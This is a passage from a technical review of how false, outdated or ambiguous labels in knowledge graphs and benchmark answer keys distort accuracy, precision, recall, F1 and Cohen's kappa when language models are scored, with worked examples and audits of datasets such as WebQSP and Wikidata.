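The closest thing to an error rate for class membership comes from Allen and Groth's 2024 audit. In a sample of about 400 listed members, the adjudicator attributed 33 disagreements between GPT-4 and Wikidata to incorrect relations in Wikidata, or about 8% of the sample. The true share could be higher, because the adjudicator reviewed only the members that GPT-4 had rejected, or lower, if the adjudicator misjudged some of them. The sample was also based on randomly chosen classes rather than randomly chosen entities, so an obscure class counts as much as a large one.

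The confusion of classes with instances has grown along with the graph. Patel-Schneider and Doğan cite earlier counts of cases in which one class is both an instance and a subclass of another. There were about 15,000 in early 2016 and more than 2 million about five years later, most of them in biology.

### Facts that were once true

WebQSP is a set of test questions built on Freebase, a graph that nobody has maintained since 2016. One question asks who is the president of Peru "now", and the reference answer is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a test that penalises a model for being up to date.

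Graphs that people still maintain can also supply outdated labels, because an evaluator usually works from a copy saved on a particular day. *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) compares Wikidata in January 2021 and February 2023 and sorts its facts into new, obsolete and static. Only the new and obsolete facts make an old copy's labels wrong. If a politician entered parliament after the copy was made, the label for "sitting member of parliament" is no, and a correct yes is counted as a false positive. If the politician has left since then, the label is yes, and a correct no is counted as a false negative. Membership of a class such as "film" doesn't expire, so the number of these errors depends on which classes the evaluator chooses.

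The effect of an outdated label also depends on the age of the model's training data. If the data and the graph are equally old, the model may repeat the graph's outdated answer and be marked correct, which is a shared error. If only the model is out of date, the label is true and the mistake is the model's.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to separate outdated answers from invented ones. For 1,342 facts, it uses the complete list of past and present holders from an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. A wrong answer counts as an "anachronism" if it names someone whose tenure had ended before the model's training cutoff. A missing successor or a wrong end date in Wikidata would therefore put some answers in the wrong category.

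Sometimes two sources disagree although each was right when it was written. Wei and colleagues found two dates for the season finale of the series *Designated Survivor*: May 2018 in a Wikipedia table and June 2019 in Wikidata. The first was correct until the series returned for another season. Such changes made up only 1.4% to 2.7% of the answers they compared. An evaluator can prevent many of these cases by putting a date in the question, for example asking whether someone was a member of parliament on the day the graph was copied.

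### An audit of 16 question-answering datasets

Zhang and colleagues found the Peruvian example while auditing 16 datasets of questions whose answers come from knowledge graphs. They randomly sampled 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ (which extends WebQSP with more complex questions), and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators reviewed every item independently and settled their differences by discussion.

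They report that 57% of the sampled items were correct on average, although their table averages 56%. The figure was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ. These two datasets matter most because about 30 papers between 2023 and 2025 tested systems that combine a language model with a graph on one or both of them. Across all the datasets, the figures ranged from 20% for MetaQA to 98.7% for FreeBaseQA. Chance could move the WebQSP figure by about 10 percentage points either way, the CWQ figure by about 6, and a figure near 50% from a sample of 60 by about 13.

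The faults include missing, false and outdated answers, as well as ambiguous questions. One question asks which heraldic supporters appear on the British coat of arms, and the reference answer gives the lion but not the unicorn. Another asks where the tennis player Andy Murray started playing, and the reference answer is a year, 2005. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" is ambiguous because it could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby* or to any of several athletes. The 43% of items that failed is not an error rate for the graphs, because a question can fail even if every triple behind it is true. Its writer may have left something out, or an annotator may have chosen the wrong answer. The published table has one figure per dataset and doesn't separate these causes.

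A smaller check by the same researchers better separates the graph's errors from other errors. They used a language model to generate new questions from Wikidata, confirmed each answer by running a query, and inspected 300 questions at random, of which eleven were defective. Nine of the defects came from how the questions were written or their answers listed. Only two came from Wikidata itself, where an editor had wrongly classed one entity as a product and another entity had no label. Wikidata's count may be low partly because the questions started from a curated list of Wikipedia's most important topics, and obscure entities probably have more errors.

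### Facts attached to the wrong entity

Software that builds a graph from text has to find the statements and then decide which entity each name refers to, a task called entity linking. The software makes mistakes at both stages. Razniewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best extraction methods found only 75% of the relations in a widely used test. A graph built by such methods lacks many facts that its sources contain, and under the closed-world assumption each missing fact counts as false.

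A linking mistake gives one entity the facts of another. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests language models with a 1,400-question quiz, partly about computer scientists listed in OpenAlex, a database of researchers and their publications. For 16 of the names, Li could find no computer scientist. Their profiles described a chemist, a virologist, a radiologist or some other researcher with the same name. All 16 came from the 100 questions about researchers in the most obscure of the quiz's seven levels.

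Such a mistake can create two false labels at once. The graph lists the chemist as a computer scientist and may leave out the namesake who did the work. A model that classifies both correctly is then scored as making a false negative on the chemist and a false positive on the namesake.

Li also checked the quiz's harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and primary sources. Four answers needed correcting, among them the founding year of Makran Medical College, which was 2015 in Wikidata and 2017 in Wikipedia. Li dropped other questions, including some whose answer named the foundry that cast a sculpture instead of the sculptor.

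An evaluator can also make a linking mistake when matching a model's answer to the graph. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* checked 76 facts against Wikidata, and only 36 (47.4%) matched exactly. Another 26 seemed to contradict it, but manual inspection showed that 24 of them were true and that the program had matched a name to the wrong Wikidata entry. The corrected accuracy is 60 out of 62, or 96.8%, excluding the 14 facts that Wikidata could neither confirm nor contradict. If those are included, Wikidata and the manual inspection together confirm 60 out of 76, or 79%.

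The comparison by Wei and colleagues has the same weakness. Between 39% and 46% of their paired answers were categorized as "different answer", depending on the model that wrote the queries. These figures can't serve as an error rate for Wikidata, because the category includes both real conflicts and cases where the query used the wrong entity or relation.

### Disagreements about what a word means

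Some labels depend on a definition that nobody has written down. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether a scientist is anyone with a doctorate or only someone employed to do research, and whether a freelancer who makes an important discovery counts. Until someone chooses a definition, no ideal list of scientists exists, so an evaluator can't say whether the graph's list is wrong.

Editors of a shared graph may define the same class differently. According to Doğan and Patel-Schneider, many editors decide where to place a class almost entirely by its name. "Food waste" can mean discarded food or the act of wasting food, and Wikidata placed the class under both meanings. If a model uses one meaning, its answers won't match labels based on the other.

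Meaning can also get lost when a program turns triples into questions. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) audits tests made up of questions about pictures. One of the tests, InfoSeek, takes its answers from Wikidata but supplies Wikipedia articles as evidence. A language model used to check the tests classified about 22% of InfoSeek's answers as unsupported by the articles, compared with about 1% in a test that took its answers from the articles themselves. It also classified 47% of InfoSeek's questions as ambiguous, often because the conversion had dropped a detail, such as whether a question about a plant's size refers to height or width. A model can give a true answer to such a question and still fail to match the label.

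Allen and Groth call disputes of this sort "metalinguistic disagreements", a term from philosophy. The two parties differ about the meaning or use of a word, not about the facts. For example, two people may agree that Sarah is 1.75 metres tall but disagree about whether that makes her "tall".

Their July 2024 experiment tested whether this happens between language models and graphs, using nine models and 250 Wikidata triples. When a model rejected a triple, an LLM judge (gpt-4o-2024-05-13) decided whether the model's rationale showed a metalinguistic disagreement. On average, the judge flagged 9.7% of the 250 triples per model, with a range from 4% for gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to 26.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. As a share of rejections alone, the figure was 40% (219 of 554 across the nine models).

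One of the flagged cases is the triple (James II of England, followed by, Mary II of England). According to the accompanying Wikipedia text, James was deposed in 1688 and replaced by his daughter Mary, who ruled jointly with her husband William III. The model, Claude 3 Haiku, repeated these facts correctly but rejected the triple. Its stated reason was that Mary had "replaced" James, whereas "followed by" implies a direct succession. Allen and Groth interpret this as a disagreement over the relation, since Wikidata has a separate "replaced by" relation.

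The same model rejected (chocolate, made from material, sugar). The text describes chocolate as made from cacao seeds, with sugar added to produce sweet chocolate. The model's output mentioned the added sugar but applied "made from" only to the primary ingredient. If the relation covers any ingredient, the triple is true of sweet chocolate. Both rejections count as false negatives, although the model's output matches Wikidata on the facts of English history and the ingredients of chocolate.

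Either case could be a plain mistake. Someone who replaces a monarch does follow that monarch in the ordinary sense, and in the rationale about chocolate, the model denies that the text mentions sugar as a material and then describes the sugar. Allen and Groth warn that humans have not validated the judge's decisions and that some of the flagged cases may be hallucinations or misreadings of the text. The results give this worry some support, because the model with the most rejections also had the highest share of them flagged (66 of 126), as one would expect if the judge sometimes misclassified poor reading as an unusual definition. The judge was also one of the nine models, so some of the rationales it assessed were its own. The experiment makes it plausible that disputes over meaning occur, but the 40% is not a reliable estimate of how often they do.

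The two kinds of disagreement need different repairs. If a fact is wrong, an editor can correct the triple, or an evaluator can give the model the right fact in the prompt. Neither repair would settle the case of chocolate. The model was not missing the fact that chocolate contains sugar, and deleting the triple would remove a statement that is true on the broader reading, while the same dispute would come up again over the next minor ingredient. Before anyone can decide whether the label is true, the evaluator has to define "made from material" in the prompt, or the graph's maintainers have to split the relation into one for main ingredients and one for all ingredients.

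Maintainers sometimes have to choose between equally sensible meanings. Wikidata's class "biological sequence" covered both a physical molecule and the order of its components, which caused around 50,000 subclass violations. Doğan and Patel-Schneider kept the second meaning because an established biological vocabulary treats such sequences as data. Another graph could just as well keep the first. If a model then called a biological sequence a concrete object, its answer would count as a true positive against that graph but a false positive against Wikidata.

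## What wrong labels do to accuracy, precision, recall and F1

False labels can lower or raise a model's score, depending on how often the model makes the same mistakes as the graph. For yes-or-no labels, an equation gives the exact relationship.

### The disagreement identity

Let m be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, r the share of reference labels that are false, and s the share of cases where both are wrong. With only two possible answers, the model and the label disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The model alone is wrong in m − s of the cases, and the label alone in r − s. Adding the two gives:

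disagreement rate = m + r − 2s

Measured accuracy is one minus this rate. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the equation for any two yes-or-no classifiers in the equivalent form agreement rate = 1 − m − r + 2s. For the ten bridges in the first section, m = 0.2, r = 0.1 and s = 0 if bridge F has the false label. If bridge J has it, m = 0.4, r = 0.1 and s = 0.1. The disagreement rate is 0.3 in both cases, so measured accuracy is 0.70.

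Suppose that a reference is wrong on 10% of cases and that an evaluator uses it to score four models:

| Model | Model error (m) | Shared error (s) | Disagreement | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy of the graph | 10% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Model A | 4% | 0% | 14% | 86% | 96% |
| Model B | 8% | 6% | 6% | 94% | 92% |

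Model B makes twice as many mistakes as model A but scores eight points higher, because six of its eight percentage points of error match false labels. The evaluator would rank the copy of the graph first, although that copy is the least accurate of the four.

Measured accuracy equals true accuracy when r = 2s, meaning the model shares exactly half of the reference errors. It is too low if the model shares fewer than half and too high if it shares more. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four cases. A classifier and the model used to check it are each wrong on two cases, and they share one error. They agree on two of the four cases, so the classifier's measured accuracy is 50%. This matches its true accuracy, even though the checking model is also right only half the time.

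Knowing how many labels are false is not enough to correct a score. If a model scores 90% against a reference with 10% false labels, its true error rate could be anything from 0% (every disagreement comes from a false label) to 20% (it repeats every false label and makes as many other errors). If it scores above 90%, it disagrees with the reference less often than the reference is wrong, which is possible only if more than half of the model's mistakes match false labels.

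### When the errors are independent

Formulas for correcting a score usually assume that the model and the reference make their mistakes independently. For a knowledge graph, this means the model is as likely to miss a member that the graph omits as one that the graph lists, and as likely to accept a non-member that the graph wrongly lists as one that the graph correctly omits. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, which deals with medical tests, considers the assumption reasonable if the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A language model and a graph that both draw on Wikipedia don't obviously meet that condition.

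The errors have to be independent among members and among non-members separately, and even then the shared error rate need not equal the product m × r. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) calls that inference algebraically fallacious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entities belong to a class. The graph omits 10 of the 50 members and wrongly lists 10 of the 950 non-members, and a model independently makes the same numbers of mistakes. Both have an error rate of 2%, so the product is 0.04%, or 0.4 shared errors per 1,000 entities. But each misses a fifth of the members, so we should expect about 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 members to be missed by both, plus about 0.1 non-members wrongly accepted by both. That makes 2.1 expected shared errors, about five times what the product gives.

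Two more measures are useful here. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-members that a classifier rejects. Write Se and Sp for the model's true values, Se_R and Sp_R for those of the reference labels, and π for the prevalence, the share of cases that truly belong to the class. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022) gives the expected size of each cell of the matrix. The share of cases where model and label both say yes, for example, is:

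π × Se × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × (1 − Sp_R)

The first term covers members that both accept, and the second covers non-members that both accept by mistake. Dividing the cells by the column totals gives the measured values:

- Measured sensitivity = v × Se + (1 − v) × (1 − Sp)
- Measured specificity = w × Sp + (1 − w) × (1 − Se)

Here v is the share of "yes" labels that are true, and w is the share of "no" labels that are true:

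- v = π × Se_R / (π × Se_R + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_R))
- w = (1 − π) × Sp_R / ((1 − π) × Sp_R + π × (1 − Se_R))

The model accepts correctly listed entities at its true recall, but it accepts wrongly listed ones only as often as it accepts any other non-member. The more false entries the list contains, the more this second rate lowers the measured recall.

If a graph omits members but never lists a false one, then v = 1 and the measured recall is correct, provided the model does not tend to miss the same members as the graph. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* works through such a case with a prevalence of 20% and a reference test that detects only half of the patients but never gives a false positive. When a second test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared with this reference, its measured sensitivity is also 80%. Its measured specificity is 82.2% (the figures imply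 a true value of 90%), because some of its correct positives are counted as false positives. If the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4 between their results among patients, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%. The measured recall of a model that recognises mainly the well-documented members of a class would be inflated in the same way by a graph that lists mainly those members.

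Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, compares independent and shared errors directly. The simulated classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and 100 of the 1,000 cases are positive. The imperfect reference is wrong on 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. In one version its errors are independent of the classifier's, and in the other the classifier shares all of them. Foody's counts give these scores:

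| | Against true labels | 10% false labels, independent errors | 10% false labels, all shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The disagreement identity gives the same accuracies. If the classifier's errors (20%) and the reference errors (10%) are independent, they coincide in 20 of 1,000 cases, so the disagreement rate is 20% + 10% − 4% = 26% and the measured accuracy is 74%. If the classifier shares all the reference errors, the disagreement rate is 20% + 10% − 20% = 10% and the measured accuracy is 90%.

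Independent errors usually lower the scores, but precision rises slightly here. The classifier loses credit for 8 correct positives that the reference marks negative, and gains credit for 18 incorrect positives that the reference also marks positive. F1 hardly moves because the gain in precision offsets part of the large loss in recall. An evaluator who looked only at F1 would conclude that the wrong labels did little harm, although they cut the measured recall from 0.80 to 0.50.

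### Why rare classes suffer most

The graph with 50 members among 1,000 entities has 20 false labels, so 98% of its labels are true. A perfect classifier scored against it gets the following matrix:

| | Reference label: yes | Reference label: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 40 true positives | 10 false positives |
| **Model: no** | 10 false negatives | 940 true negatives |

Its accuracy is 98%, but its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, and its Cohen's kappa is 0.79. Most of the accuracy comes from the 940 true negatives, which F1 ignores. The 20 false labels lower F1 much more than accuracy because only 50 of the 1,000 entities are members.

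If the number of false labels stays the same and only the number of members changes, accuracy remains at 98% while F1 varies widely:

| True members among 1,000 entities | Accuracy of a perfect classifier | F1 of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A perfect classifier's answers match the truth, so its measured precision is the share of true class members that the graph lists, and its measured recall is the share of listed entities that truly belong to the class. Its measured F1 therefore equals the graph's own F1 against the truth. If the graph's list of a rare class has an F1 of 0.80, a perfect classifier scores 0.80, and a model can score higher only by repeating some of the graph's mistakes.

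Scores also depend on how the evaluator draws the sample. Suppose the evaluator tests the perfect classifier on all 50 listed entities and a random 50 of the 950 unlisted ones, as Allen and Groth did when they sampled equal numbers for each class. Ten of the "yes" labels are false, but only about 1% of the "no" labels are. The classifier's accuracy falls from 0.98 to about 0.89, and its F1 rises from 0.80 to about 0.88. Neither the graph nor the classifier has changed, so scores from a balanced sample can't be compared with scores from a whole graph.

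*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated the effect of wrong labels in medical imaging. Hospitals increasingly use LLMs to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and then score image-reading models against those labels. The simulation generated 10,000 cases at a prevalence of 10%, 30%, 70% or 90%, and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%.

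A perfect image-reading model had a measured sensitivity of only about 53% when the prevalence was 10% and the labels had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients, these labels mark all 1,000 sick patients as sick, along with 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. The model identifies only the 1,000 who are actually sick, so it matches 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels. The paper's abstract gives the labels' specificity as 95%, but its results section gives 90%, and 95% would yield a measured sensitivity of 69%. At a prevalence of 90%, labels that miss 10% of the sick patients instead reduce the model's measured specificity to about 53%.

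The same paper also calculates how much the overlap between the model's errors and the labels' errors could matter. Its example has a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, a prevalence of 10%, and labels with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The measured sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to 100%, depending only on which cases the model and the labels got wrong. Once the labels' specificity dropped below 95%, the measured sensitivity was too low whatever the overlap, because the labels contained more false positives than the model produced and the model could not match them all.

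Many classes in a knowledge graph contain far fewer than 10% of its entities. If a class has 1,000 members among a million entities, and the graph lists all of them but also wrongly lists one in every thousand non-members, about half of its "yes" labels are false. A perfect model would then have a measured recall of about 50%, even though 99.9% of the graph's labels are correct.

### The same answers under three answer keys

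These examples are constructed, and real evaluations rarely show how a score would change with better labels. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of real systems before and after the labels were corrected, with the systems' answers unchanged. Each system reads a word in a sentence and picks its meaning from the senses listed in WordNet, a lexical database. For example, "field" may refer to farmland or to an area with oil beneath it. Human annotators chose the reference labels, so the study gives no error rate for facts in a knowledge graph.

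The study uses three answer keys for the same 4,861 items: the Raganato benchmark of 2017, Maru and colleagues' 2022 correction of it, and a further correction called lexEN.

Philippov and colleagues built lexEN from the 4,917 items in Maru's version. They ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged for review the 363 items whose labels were disputed by at least six of the variants. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose a sense for each flagged item, without knowing the existing label or which sense a model had preferred. But their screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or automated systems had considered plausible, which may have influenced their choices. A sense became the new label if at least two of the three lexicographers chose it.

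The lexicographers changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The other 56 items were dropped, 27 because at least two lexicographers could not answer and 29 because all three disagreed. One of the changed labels was for "the past week", which the old key defined as "seven consecutive days starting on Sunday" and the new key defines as any seven consecutive days. The remaining 4,554 items kept their labels without review.

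| System | Type | Raganato | Maru | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | LLM | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | LLM | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LLM | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| SANDWiCH | Supervised system | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | Supervised system | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| BEM | Supervised system | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Every system answers every item, so accuracy equals the version of F1 usual in this field. The supervised systems are specialised programs trained on sentences with labelled word senses.

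SANDWiCH ranks first among the 11 systems on the oldest key but sixth on both corrected keys, more than nine points behind the leader on lexEN. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on Maru's key and GPT-5.5 on lexEN, but the differences among the top three on lexEN are not statistically significant. The change of leader between the corrected keys may therefore be due to chance, but SANDWiCH's fall is much too large to be explained that way.

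The systems' scores changed by such different amounts because ConSeC had matched far more of the false labels in Maru's key than GPT-5.5 had. When lexEN replaced that key, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right and only 5 went from right to wrong. For ConSeC, the counts were 113 and 79. Each answer that went from right to wrong had matched one of the 211 false labels in the old key.

When a word has more than two senses, a system and a label can both be wrong and still disagree. The identity needs another term, u, for the share of such cases: disagreement = m + r − 2s − u. With lexEN as the truth, GPT-5.5 has m = 4.4%, r = 4.3%, s = 0.1% and u = 0.3%. The predicted disagreement with Maru's key is 8.2%, which matches the measured accuracy of 91.8%.

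GPT-5.5's low number of shared errors is partly a result of how items were selected. The lexicographers reviewed an item only if most of the GPT-5.5 variants gave an answer that differed from its label, so a false label that matched their answers would have stayed in the key. Every correction also moved a label towards a reading that some leading model had given. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this bias and check for it with models that were not used in the selection. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last correction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 2.8, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. The gain is therefore not limited to one model family, but the check can't rule out mistakes that all the leading models share. For instance, in the phrase "180-page negotiation text", all three leading models matched the old label, which defined "negotiation" as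 a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating.

Some of the 211 changes also concern distinctions that experts disagree on. All three lexicographers gave the same answer for only 35.5% of the reviewed items. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses and rescored the same answers, GPT-5.5's score rose from 94.7% on the oldest key to 98.7% on lexEN, a gain of 4 points instead of 10. More than half of the original gain thus came from distinctions between closely related senses, which are similar to the disputes over class definitions described in the previous section.

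### What F1 still measures, and when rankings survive

F1 against a knowledge graph measures how closely the model's list of members matches the graph's list. That is the right thing to measure if a team wants a model to reproduce the decisions of Wikidata's editors. But F1 can't show which list is better, because it treats the two alike. If the evaluator scored the graph against the model's answers instead, false positives and false negatives would swap, as would precision and recall, and F1 would stay the same.

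An evaluator who only wants to choose between two models needs less than a correct score, since it is enough for the order to be right. Suppose that model 2 has a higher true error rate than model 1. By the disagreement identity, model 2 also gets the lower measured accuracy if and only if:

m₂ − m₁ > 2 × (s₂ − s₁)

When two models are scored against the same labels, the number of false labels cancels out, and only the difference in shared errors distorts the gap between them. In the earlier example, model B's error is 4 points higher than model A's, but its shared error is 6 points higher. The order reverses because 4 is less than twice 6. Shared errors can't exceed r, the share of false labels, so a model with a measured lead of more than 2r is always the better one. With 2% false labels, a lead of more than 4 points is enough, but with 10% the lead would have to exceed 20 points.

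Similar reversals occur in link prediction, where a model ranks candidates for the missing part of a triple and scores higher the closer the reference answer is to the top. The score drops if the model ranks a true answer missing from the graph above the one the graph contains. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) shows that the model with the lower reported score may therefore perform better on the complete graph. Moon, Kang and Ko argue in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) that a good measure should keep models in the same order whether or not the graph is complete. They tested six models on six graphs and report that their measure does this more consistently than the usual ones.

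Independent label errors can also put models in the wrong order. The ranking by accuracy stays correct, apart from chance variation, if members and non-members are equally likely to be mislabelled and fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But knowledge graphs tend to omit members more often than they list false ones, which favours models that reject too many entities. Suppose 500 of 1,000 entities belong to a class and the graph lists only 300 of them, with no false entries. A cautious model misses 100 members and accepts no non-members. A generous model finds all 500 members but also accepts 80 non-members.

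| | Cautious model, true | Generous model, true | Cautious model, measured | Generous model, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| F1 | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| Average of recall and specificity | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.786 | 0.800 |

The generous model is better on all three measures, but when scored against the graph it has lower accuracy and slightly lower F1 than the cautious model. About 40 of the 100 positives the cautious model misses are also missing from the graph, so those misses count as correct.

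The average of recall and specificity keeps the right order. From the formulas for independent errors, it follows that:

measured recall + measured specificity − 1 = (v + w − 1) × (Se + Sp − 1)

The factor v + w − 1 depends only on the labels, so it shrinks every model's result by the same proportion and, as long as the factor is positive, doesn't change their order. According to *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), which credits Menon and colleagues with the proof, this average is the only measure based on the two error rates for which the best classifier doesn't depend on the class sizes or the rates of false labels. Allen and Groth report this average in their AUC column, so that column is a safer basis than F1 for ranking their seven models, provided that the models' errors are independent of the graph's.

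When models' errors are correlated with the reference's, a comparison between two models can still hold if both share the reference's mistakes to a similar extent. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The measured differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly wrong only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Comparisons of odds ratios were distorted even when the errors were uncorrelated. For knowledge graphs, the riskiest comparison is therefore between a model that learned from the graph's triples and one that did not, since the first can score higher by repeating the graph's mistakes.

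## What Cohen's kappa can and cannot show

Allen and Groth used Cohen's kappa, rather than accuracy or F1, to decide whether their classifiers agreed well with the two knowledge graphs. Kappa measures how much two labellers agree, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for pairs of human raters.

### The chance correction

In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland shows with an example how raw agreement can mislead. One observer says yes for 20 of 100 subjects, and another says no every time. They agree on 80 subjects, although the second observer's answers contain no information. A language model that answered no to every question about a rare class would likewise agree with a knowledge graph on most questions, and its answers would be just as uninformative.

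Write p_o for the share of cases on which the two labellers agree. Write p_e for the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall proportion of yes answers but handed them out without looking at the cases. Then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could take. Kappa is 1 when the labellers agree completely and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, as Bland's two observers do. It is negative when they agree less often than that.

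For GPT-4 and Wikidata, the rebuilt matrix has 310 true positives, 354 true negatives, 46 false positives and 90 false negatives. The calculation takes four steps:

- The observed agreement is (310 + 354) / 800 = 0.83.
- Wikidata's label is yes in 400 of the 800 cases (0.5), and GPT-4's answer is yes in 356 (0.445).
- By chance, both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.445 = 0.2225 of the cases and no in 0.5 × 0.555 = 0.2775, so the chance agreement is 0.5.
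- Kappa is (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.66.

The published kappa is 0.660. Bland's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.71. The formula treats the 800 cases as independent, but they come from only 20 classes, so the true interval is wider.

### Why kappa adds nothing on a balanced sample

The chance agreement is exactly 0.5 because half of the reference labels are yes. If the model says yes in a share a of the cases, the chance agreement is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − a), which is 0.5 whatever the value of a. The formula then reduces to:

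κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1

*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* proves that chance agreement is one half if and only if at least one of the two labellers divides its answers evenly between the two labels. On a balanced sample, kappa is therefore accuracy rescaled so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1.

Allen and Groth's results follow this rule closely. For five of the seven models, the kappa with Wikidata is within 0.002 of 2 × accuracy − 1. The exceptions are gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-70b-chat-hf, whose accuracy and AUC also differ from each other, probably because some of their answers were missing. On CaLiGraph, where a few classes had fewer than 20 non-members, every kappa is slightly lower than the rule predicts. But all 14 kappas, on both graphs, are within about 0.01 of 2 × AUC − 1. Accuracy, AUC and kappa are therefore nearly the same measurement here,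 and high values on all three should not be counted as three separate signs of good alignment.

### Rare classes and the kappa paradoxes

Kappa does differ from accuracy when members are rare. In the earlier example of a perfect classifier scored on 1,000 entities, the graph and the classifier each say yes 50 times and they agree on 980 entities. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the cases and no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance agreement is 0.905, so:

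κ = (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.79

With the same 20 false labels, kappa is 0.49 if the class has 20 members, 0.89 if it has 100 and 0.96 if it has 500. The corresponding F1 scores are 0.50, 0.90 and 0.98. Kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows and the other three cells of the confusion matrix stay the same, so the two scores are nearly equal for a rare class.

Thompson and Walter described this dependence on prevalence in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988). Two years later, Feinstein and Cicchetti presented it as the first of two paradoxes: two raters can agree on almost everything and still have a low kappa if nearly all their answers fall into one category. Their second paradox concerns raters who use the categories in different proportions. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* illustrates it with pairs of observers who agree on 80% of cases:

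| | Both yes | Only first says yes | Only second says yes | Both no | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Pair 2 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 0.62 |

The observers in the first pair both say yes 70% of the time. In the second pair, one says yes 60% of the time and the other 40%, yet this pair has the higher kappa. Observers who say yes at similar rates are expected to agree more often by chance, so the formula subtracts more.

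The same paper considers such lopsided pairs rare in practice, since researchers usually employ experts or train their observers. That reason doesn't apply to a knowledge graph and a language model, because nobody trains them to assign a class equally often. If a graph omits many members of a common class and the model finds them, the graph can easily assign the class to less than half of the items while the model assigns it to more than half.

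One reply to the paradoxes, which the paper takes from a 2005 article by Vach, is that they follow from the definition of kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. When two raters both say no 95% of the time, they have little room to exceed chance, and a low kappa correctly reflects that. On this view, there is no reason to abandon kappa, but it should not be read as a measure of how much the raters agree.

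In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) object that "chance agreement" has no clear meaning, because no rater who guesses blindly would say yes exactly as often as the rater under study. They prefer to read kappa as a measure of reliability, meaning the share of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between the cases. That share depends on the cases, so for two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, kappa ranges from 0.00 to 0.81 as the prevalence changes.

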